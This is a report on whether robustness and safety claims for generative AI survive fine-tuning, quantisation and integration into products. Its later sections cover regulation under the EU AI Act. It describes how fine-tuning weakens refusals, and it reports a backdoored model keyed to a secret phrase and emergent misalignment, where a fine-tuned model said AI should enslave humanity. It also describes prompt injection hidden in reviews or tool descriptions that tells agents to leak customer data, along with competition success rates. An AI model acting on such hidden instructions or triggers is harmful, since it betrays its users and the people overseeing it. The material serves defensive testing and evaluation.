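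| Clause | Picture in, text out | Text in, picture out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain with stated attributes (Part 2) | Fits the picture, but the tester must also fix or limit the question | Needs a defined use, as for a chat model |
| Stability (Part 2) | Fits labels; free text needs a judge to group the replies | Fails for single pictures because the seed changes them |
| Sensitivity (Part 2) | Fits if the reply is a number | Needs a score, because pixel distance misleads |
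| Drop in performance (Part 3) | Fits questions with known answers | Fits if people have validated the score and the tester uses many seeds |
| Share of failed tests (Part 3) | Fits if the damage leaves the right answer unchanged | Fits if each test compares sets of pictures |
| Errors under a maximum perturbation (Part 3) | Fits, with ε as the limit | Lacks a limit that reliably preserves the prompt's meaning |

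## Does a robustness claim survive fine-tuning?

Every robustness test or proof applies to a particular set of weights, and companies often change those weights afterwards. Suppose a developer finds that its general-purpose model refuses 99% of prohibited requests and publishes the result. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. The hospital can rely on the developer's figure only if the fine-tuning left the refusals unchanged.

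### Why the first result may not carry over

Changing a model's weights can invalidate a robustness proof without changing any of the answers a tester would check. In the earlier proof for a simple image classifier, "car" led by 0.6, and changing each pixel value by up to 0.02 could lower that lead by at most 0.4, to 0.2. Suppose further training leaves the lead at 0.6 but raises the sum of the weights' absolute values from 20 to 35. The same pixel changes can now lower the lead by up to 0.7, enough to change the label. The classifier still labels the unaltered photograph correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that the guarantee no longer holds.

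A guarantee survives fine-tuning if it doesn't depend on the model's weights. The insurer's software would accept only six labels however much the insurer fine-tuned its letter sorter. The erase-and-check proof would still hold for a fine-tuned chat model, because the proof covers only the separate filter. Refusal training works by changing the model's weights, so its effects may not survive further fine-tuning.

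Several findings suggest that refusals are easy to disturb. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises three explanations from earlier research: safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, it depends on a small share of the weights, and further training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned from its much larger original dataset. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the second. When the researchers copied weights from models with safety training into versions without it, one type of layer restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as another. However, copying more layers sometimes reduced refusals, so the share of weights that has changed can't be used to work out how much of a safeguard remains.

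### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers, for one pass through each. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent the models 330 prohibited requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

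| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18 before training. The starting figure varies between training datasets because each has its own system prompt. Safety declined more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, so a repeat test that covered only a few categories could miss the damage.

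Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. With 250 such examples mixed into Alpaca, the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, both about four times the original 5.5%.

These models are now old, and harmless data may do less damage to newer ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. But they also showed that harmless-looking data can still weaken refusals.

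*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound, and *SPQR* (2025) reports it in image generators. In the image study, harmful output returned while the quality of the pictures and their faithfulness to the prompt often stayed the same or improved, so a company that checked only whether fine-tuning had improved its product could have missed the harm.

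### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the new data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

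Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It also occurred in other models, including one from Alibaba, but according to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. The two named models date from 2024, and the 20% figure applies only to the selected questions, so it doesn't measure how often users of a current model would get such answers.

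The context of the training examples seems to matter as much as their content. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that the effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A developer therefore cannot predict how a dataset will change a model just by listing the subjects it covers.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varied between questions, and that the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how fine-tuning would change the answer. These predictions could help a tester decide which answers to check first, but they are too weak to replace the test.

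Further training can repair the damage from fine-tuning, but the repair may be incomplete. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model described a photograph as an unrelated skydiving scene after narrow training, and a judge model gave the reply a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model's description of the same picture still scored 55 because it relied on stereotypes.

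### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive later training. Under Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, resistance to fine-tuning can be a robustness claim. The target might be the share of prohibited requests the model refuses, and the changes might be all fine-tuning runs on up to a million tokens. ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft has no measure of this kind because its perturbations are changes to the input.

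*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards withstand tampering in 21 models with public weights, five of which had extra defences. It tried nine kinds of tampering, covering accidental and malicious changes, with 40 settings for each kind on each model. It then looked for the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, a model that agreed to everything but could no longer give useful answers might look dangerous.

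The harm score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected how willing, specific and convincing the replies were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including those with extra defences. No developer of these models could therefore promise that the refusals would survive once the weights were public. These results came from a deliberate search for the highest scores, so they don't show what will happen to a hospital that fine-tunes a model in good faith.

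Claims by the inventors of such defences also need independent checks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (updates of the weights). When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they found no loss of ability in other subjects.

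The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not improve their scores on questions about biological threats, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

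This is good evidence that a safety property can survive fine-tuning, but the property is a lack of knowledge rather than a tendency to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for general tendencies, such as trying to comply with harmful requests or producing abuse, which requires no rare facts.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such information in the prompt. The models were also small and had no training as chat assistants, and the researchers measured their knowledge with relatively harmless substitute questions.

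O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms. They think collecting good data may be the harder part for an attacker. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

### Quantisation

Companies also change weights when they make models smaller through quantisation, which stores each weith fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.35. Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies about a quarter of the size of the originals, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Third parties often make these copies with a single command.

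If deployment changes a network's numerical precision or the software that runs it, ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft recommends using statistical methods to check that the network still meets its thresholds. Where applicable, this check must consider the effects on each mathematical operation and of performing calculations in a different order. This advice is sound for language models, provided that the thresholds include one for safeguards.

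Testing only the quality of a model's answers does not show whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, even though the copy's quality score was 8 points higher than the original's. A company that tested safety only when quality looked poor would have approved this copy.

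The number of bits does not reliably predict how much refusals will change either. In one popular format with roughly four bits per weight, refusals, as scored by a judge model, changed by less than 3 points in all six models tested. In each of two other 4-bit formats, they changed by more than 50 points in at least one model.

Kaya's experiment shows how to tell a real shift from ordinary changes in individual replies. He compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantised copies. In one test, the judge's verdict differed between the original and the 8-bit copy on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. A different answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantisation has damaged a safeguard.

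Two of the three 4-bit copies shifted, in opposite directions. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and its copy with 34.8%. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had answered and answered 13 that the original had refused. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmless requests from jailbreaks. In a test that began each reply with a compliant opening, harmful replies rose from 18.0% for the original Qwen2.5-3B to 24.2% for its copy. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

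Kaya then altered the weights by the same amounts but in shuffled or random patterns, which on average had almost no effect. When he reversed the direction of the real rounding errors, the shift in behaviour also reversed. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, and a result for one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another.

The two studies report opposite results even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that 4-bit copies refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's quantised copy refused more jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts and mostly different quantisation methods. Larger models may be less sensitive to quantisation, but neither study tested models above about 7 billion weights. Until somebody does, the safest course is to compare each quantised copy with its original on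 the same harmful and harmless prompts.

### Re-assessment when a model changes hands

The Part 3 draft also has requirements for networks that change during use. If a network keeps learning, the organisation must assess the updated version on both the old and new kinds of data, and keep a record. If the organisation plans a later re-evaluation, it must repeat the original tests and document how the network and its domain have changed. If these requirements applied to the hospital, it would have to test the fine-tuned model on discharge letters and repeat the developer's refusal tests.

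These requirements work best when one organisation controls the model throughout its life. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many organisations may hold or change copies of it. Its developer may never learn that the hospital has fine-tuned it. The hospital may not have the developer's test prompts or records, and a software supplier could later make a 4-bit copy of the hospital's version without them. If the developer finds a fault, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

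The draft distinguishes between networks whose weights stay fixed in operation and networks that learn continuously. A model that another organisation fine-tunes once does not clearly belong to either group. The hospital could treat its version as a new system and repeat the assessment with its own domain, perturbations and thresholds. This would meet the draft's requirements, but the developer's assessment would save the hospital little work.

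A closed model is easier to re-assess when customers fine-tune it through the developer's own service. Qi and colleagues point out that the developer can add refusal examples to the training data and test each new version before releasing it. The developer can also keep its separate filters in place, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

Repeating a standard test may still miss deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of plain prohibited requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model. A good result on a modified model is therefore more convincing if the tester knows who modified it and what data they used.

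### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes the test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

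The guidelines' indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

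A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. The one-third criterion does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer remains responsible for it.

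The criterion measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how that training affected the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning run used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. This took about 0.06% of the original compute, or one 600th of the threshold. Most earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. At the same number of tokens per step, 300 steps would use about one 20,000th of the threshold. Quantisation involves little or no training, so a 4-bit copy would stay below the threshold even if its refusals had fallen by 68 points.

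The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to support innovation, because most companies that adapt a model avoid a provider's duties. A low threshold would burden thousands of harmless projects, including the hospital's. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

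The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that a small modification that removes a model's safeguards has significantly changed its systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. The FAQ weakens this argument because it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and defines those circumstances by the one-third criterion.

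The hospital would therefore almost certainly not become a provider of the model, although its use of the model may give it other duties under the AI Act. The developer would remain responsible for the original version, but its assessment would not cover the hospital's changes. Qi and colleagues, writing before the AI Act, thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable if fine-tuning removed a safeguard and the model then caused harm. They advised companies that fine-tune a model to invest as much in its safety as the original developer did.

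## Does a robustness claim survive integration into a product?

A company that builds a model into a product, called an integrator, can change how the model behaves without changing its weights. The integrator writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and other software, and adds filters. The model's provider usually ran its tests without these additions, so the results may not apply to the product.

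### From a model to a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant on a general-purpose model. The provider reports that the model refuses 99% of prohibited requests typed by a user. The shop then adds six components.

| Addition | New inputs | New or costlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the returns policy | 2,000 words of instructions before every message | The assistant promises a refund that the policy rules out |
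| Retrieved documents | Product pages, reviews and emails, some of them by strangers | The assistant repeats a false safety claim from a review |
| Tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending messages | Text from other companies' software, such as a parcel carrier's | The shop loses money or reveals a customer's address |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | One mistake affects many later conversations |
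| Filter | None | The filter blocks a complaint about a dangerously sharp table edge |
| Second model that summarises long complaints | Summaries with errors | The assistant refunds the wrong item |

Of the components a product adds to a model, tools most increase the harm a mistake can do. Staff can correct a wrong sentence about refunds, but they may be unable to recover money the assistant has paid out. A failure rate of one in 1,000 might therefore be acceptable when the assistant only answers questions about refunds but far too high when it issues them.

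The assistant with its tools is an agent, a system in which a model takes actions over several steps. The harness is the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection diverts a model from its user's task through instructions hidden in material the model reads. For example, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant which of two sofas has better reviews, and one review contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to send the customer's address to an outside company. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attack can work because the model receives the shop's instructions, the question and the reviews as one run of text. Language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*.

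Prompt injection fits ISO/IEC's idea of robustness better than jailbreaks do. The hidden sentence perturbs the input without changing the customer's request, so the set of acceptable outputs stays the same. The tester can tell that sending the address is wrong without a usage policy. The tester still has to separate instructions from information, because the assistant's answer should change if the shop updates its policy page to shorten the return period from 30 days to 14.

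### How often agents follow hidden instructions

AgentDojo simulates office software, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A program checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the attacker succeeded, which avoids using a judge model that the hidden text could mislead. In tests of GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the cases on the chat service, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks like these had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

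Attacks succeed more often when people can adjust them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. Attacks through outside material succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Across both kinds, about 3% of individual attempts succeeded.

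A later competition covered only hidden instructions and added the condition that the agent's final reply give the user no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can respond to the agent's behaviour over several turns might succeed more often.

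By autumn 2026, attacks from this competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They used an automated attacker in 100 scenarios and varied the AI model that ran the attacker. In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data after the user had booked a tutor. These actions were usually harmless, so a model can't pass the test merely by recognising dangerous ones. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attack failed.

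| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

A provider could truthfully report that Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attacks in all 100 scenarios or in only 66, depending on the attacker and the number of attempts. Neither figure predicts how often a product would cause harm, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the model, and a model that follows a harmless hidden instruction might still refuse a harmful one.

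### The same model behind different software

The result also depends on where the hidden text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text either in a tool's results or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the results and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Among the 13 models tested, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, so a shop that chose the safer of two models from one kind of test might have chosen the riskier one for its product. The effect was larger for some models than others. Testing only tool results understated the higher of a model's two attack success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points.

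Changing the harness can also make a large difference. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 58.8% of the time in OpenAI's harness and 38.6% in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The agents in this study resisted hidden instructions better than direct attacks, the reverse of the result in the 2025 competition. DTap's hidden instructions followed common patterns, while the competitors kept adjusting theirs.

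Smaller differences are harder to interpret. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 120 attack cases in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent's actions do no real damage. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in the OpenClaw harness, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. With 120 cases per harness, the 8.6-point gap between the lowest and highest rates could easily be due to chance. The breakdown by type of harm is more useful to an integrator. In OpenClaw, the model never passed on login details or carried out a destructive action, but attempts to extract other data succeeded 65% of the time.

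A harness can also change results when nobody is attacking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six models through four tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and over-refusal, first directly and then in three harnesses. On average across all models and tests, two harnesses changed the share of safe answers by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the questions, so part of the fall comes from the form of the test. On the flattery test, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a provider can't correct its own results for a customer's harness by subtracting a standard amount.

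### Products that are more robust than their models

An integrator knows what its product is for, so it can use protections that the provider of a general-purpose model cannot. The shop can restrict the assistant to questions about orders and furniture, filter its inputs and outputs, limit what each tool may do, and send difficult cases to staff.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that limits an agent's tools. The model selects the tools it needs from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text, and the harness disables the rest. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant needs only the order lookup tool, so a hidden instruction to pay a refund has no effect. With this defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. It doesn't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. It also fails if the agent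 can't plan its tools in advance. If the agent keeps its context between tasks, a hidden instruction could take effect later, when a new task enables the tool it requires.

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC accepts that an organisation can achieve robustness by "technical or organizational measures", including handing control to an operator. The tester can then assess whether the system correctly detects when to hand over control. Suppose 2% of hidden instructions would make the shop's model request an improper refund. If a filter stops 80% of these requests and staff reject 90% of the rest, the rate falls to 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04%, one-fiftieth of the model's own rate. This calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but a plausible story that gets past the model may also get past the filter and the staff.

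When the assistant hands a refund to an employee for approval, the approval screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the payment software. The attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no trace in the agent's final reply, so an employee who sees only the assistant's summary might approve a fraudulent refund. The trigger for the handover should also be easy to test. A rule that sends every refund above £100 to staff doesn't depend on recognising an attack, whereas a detector for inputs from outside the domain may miss a malicious review because it can look like any other review.

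Protections can make a product less useful, and they can fail. The injection detector in AgentDojo raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Separately, Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with the defences that Google supplies to customers. An automated attacker allowed 25 attempts still succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

### Reachability for agents

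Most robustness tests check one output at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Kurakin and colleagues mention an agent that lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. These are all routine administrative tasks, but together they lock the owner out of the files.

Reachability is the closest of the four properties in Part 2 to this kind of failure, because it concerns whether an agent can end up in a failure state. ISO/IEC distinguishes deterministic environments, where the question is whether the agent can reach such a state at all, from environments that involve chance, where the question is how likely it is to do so.

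Checking reachability requires a model of the environment, and nobody has one for the user of an open chat model. For an agent, part of the environment is ordinary software, such as the shop's order system, which the developer can describe exactly. To avoid having to predict messages, the developer can assume the worst case, in which any text may arrive and the model may call any permitted tool in any order.

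Suppose the assistant has four tools, which look up an order, read reviews, pay a refund and send a message. The harness allows at most six calls per conversation. Counting shorter sequences, there are

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

possible sequences of tools, which a program can check in full. The number stays this small only if the model can't choose other details freely. The shop therefore writes the refund tool so that it pays the exact price of one of the logged-in customer's own orders, once, to the card used for the purchase. The program can now prove that no sequence sends money to a stranger or refunds more than the price.

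The assistant can still reach one failure state, in which it refunds a sofa that the customer has kept. The shop can prevent this by having the tool pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned sofa. The proof then holds for any model and any hidden instruction, as long as the real software matches the description. It doesn't cover the assistant's messages, which may still contain bad advice.

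Without such limits, the shop has to estimate the probability of failure from sample conversations, which may not include the rare sequences that lead to a failure state. Attackers make the estimate even less reliable because they choose the text most likely to work, rather than picking it at random from last month's reviews.

### What a provider can pass on

A provider's evidence is useful only if the integrator knows the conditions under which it was produced. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims report task performance, attack results, the versions of the model and harness, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted material. Kurakin and colleagues' results show that claims should also report the strength of the attacker and the number of attempts.

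It is safer to assume that a bad test result applies to the product than that a good one does. If a model followed hidden instructions in the provider's tests, the shop should assume that its assistant can do so too, unless something in the product prevents it. A good result is weak evidence about an entry point that the provider didn't test, but it can still help the shop decide where to start testing. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's environments to predict whether a model would be more vulnerable to text in a tool's results or in the tool's description. In the fourth environment, the prediction was right 76.9% of the time.

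| Subject | What the provider can pass on | What the integrator must test |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | Success rates by type of harm, with the system prompt and filters used | The same requests with the product's own prompt and filters |
| Hidden instructions | Success rates by entry point, attacker and number of attempts | Every entry point in the product, including tools from other companies |
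| Typing errors and rewording | Drops in accuracy on described test sets | The drop on real customers' messages, against the integrator's own threshold |
| Filters | Rates of missed attacks and false alarms | False alarms on the product's ordinary traffic |
| Sequences of actions | Results for sample tools in a sandbox | The product's own permissions, action limits and handovers |
| Updates | Notice of each new version and its known weaknesses | The affected tests, before the new version goes live |

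The integrator also has to repeat tests when its own product changes. ISO/IEC's draft calls for checks during use that the system's domain of use is still compatible with the one the organisation validated. If the shop connects a new carrier's tracking tool, text written by strangers can reach the assistant by a new route, even though the model and the customers haven't changed.

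## What do generative AI profiles, laws and codes of practice require?

Whether the furniture shop or its model's provider must run any of these tests depends on where they do business. The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice helps providers of the most advanced models comply with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in its Generative AI Profile. China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets numerical pass marks. Singapore has drafted a starter kit for companies that test their own applications.

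| Document | Whose duty | Failures covered | Test | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Errors, faults and attacks | Not specified | An "appropriate" level | Technical documentation, checked before sale |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | Records of the testing |
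| AI Act, Article 5(1a) | Providers of any AI system | Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Not specified | Safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Large-scale harm | State-of-the-art evaluations | Set by each signatory | A report to the EU's AI Office |
| NIST's profile | Nobody (voluntary) | 12 risks of generative AI | Suggested actions, including simulated attacks | None | Suggested records |
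| China's 2024 requirements | Providers of services to the public | 31 risks, mostly about content | Banks of test questions | Fixed percentages | An assessment for the regulator |
| Singapore's starter kit | Nobody (voluntary) | Four risks of applications | Suggested tests | None | The developer's own results |

### Article 15 applies to systems, not models

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a university place. A language model is only one component of such a system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) lists others, including the user interface, databases and the software that processes the model's inputs and outputs.

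The same model can therefore fall under Article 15 in one product and not in another. A company that builds it into software for ranking job applicants has to make the whole product robust, but Article 15 doesn't apply when an employee uses the model to write a wedding speech. It almost certainly wouldn't cover the furniture shop's assistant either. It would probably cover the hospital's dose assistant if that counted as a medical device that an outside body has to check.

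According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data or feeding it adversarial examples.

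Nolte and colleagues read "robustness" in the Act as protection against accidents and "cybersecurity" as protection against attacks. On this reading, robustness would cover a customer's typing errors, while cybersecurity would cover jailbreaks and prompt injection. ISO/IEC's definition of robustness covers both, because it refers to "any circumstances". A provider who tests robustness only in the Act's narrower sense would therefore leave out the attacks that ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft includes.

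Under a 2026 amendment, a product that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This doesn't cover the article's robustness requirements, so a provider would still have to show that ordinary errors don't make the product fail.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

An "appropriate" level sounds lower than one that is "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading the second phrase as an explanation of the first. They also point out that the Act takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and allows some remaining risk. "As resilient as possible" therefore cannot mean that a provider has to remove every weakness, however difficult that is.

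Tamponi and colleagues found no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds in Article 15. Its second paragraph only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This matters because the choice of metric can determine whether a system looks robust. Suppose the recruitment software screens 1,000 applications, 100 of them from qualified people. It finds 90 of the qualified applicants and rejects 890 of the 900 others, so its accuracy is 98%. After typing errors are added to the applications, it finds only 70 of the qualified applicants but still rejects 890 of the others. Its accuracy falls only to 96%, but the share of qualified applicants it finds falls from 90% to 70%.

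Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever metric makes the system look best, which they call "robustness hacking". ISO/IEC requires an organisation to set and justify its threshold beforehand. This would make robustness hacking harder, but only if the organisation also fixed the metric beforehand.

The Act doesn't define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a performance score varies over time. By that measure, a system with monthly accuracies of 94%, 95% and 94% performs more consistently than one with 99%, 89% and 95%, although both average about 94.3%. Differences between replies to the same prompt would matter only if they made the score vary over time. This reading suits language models because it doesn't require identical wording, but the Act doesn't specify how much variation is too much.

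Nolte and colleagues also argue that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. For a language model, the provider would also need to test the assembled product, because testing the model alone would not show how hidden instructions could reach it through the product.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for generative AI are now as follows.

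| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 5(1a), on safeguards against certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for regulated products, such as medical devices |

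Providers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Omnibus's more generous rule for high-risk systems, a system already on the market when Article 15 starts to apply must comply with that article only if its design later changes significantly. The provider may keep selling copies of the unchanged design. High-risk systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

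It isn't clear how this rule applies to a product whose provider replaces the underlying language model. The screens, tools and purpose may stay the same, but the new model could respond differently to typing errors or hidden instructions. Replacing the model is therefore a significant change for robustness, and the provider should repeat the tests even if the law turns out not to require it.

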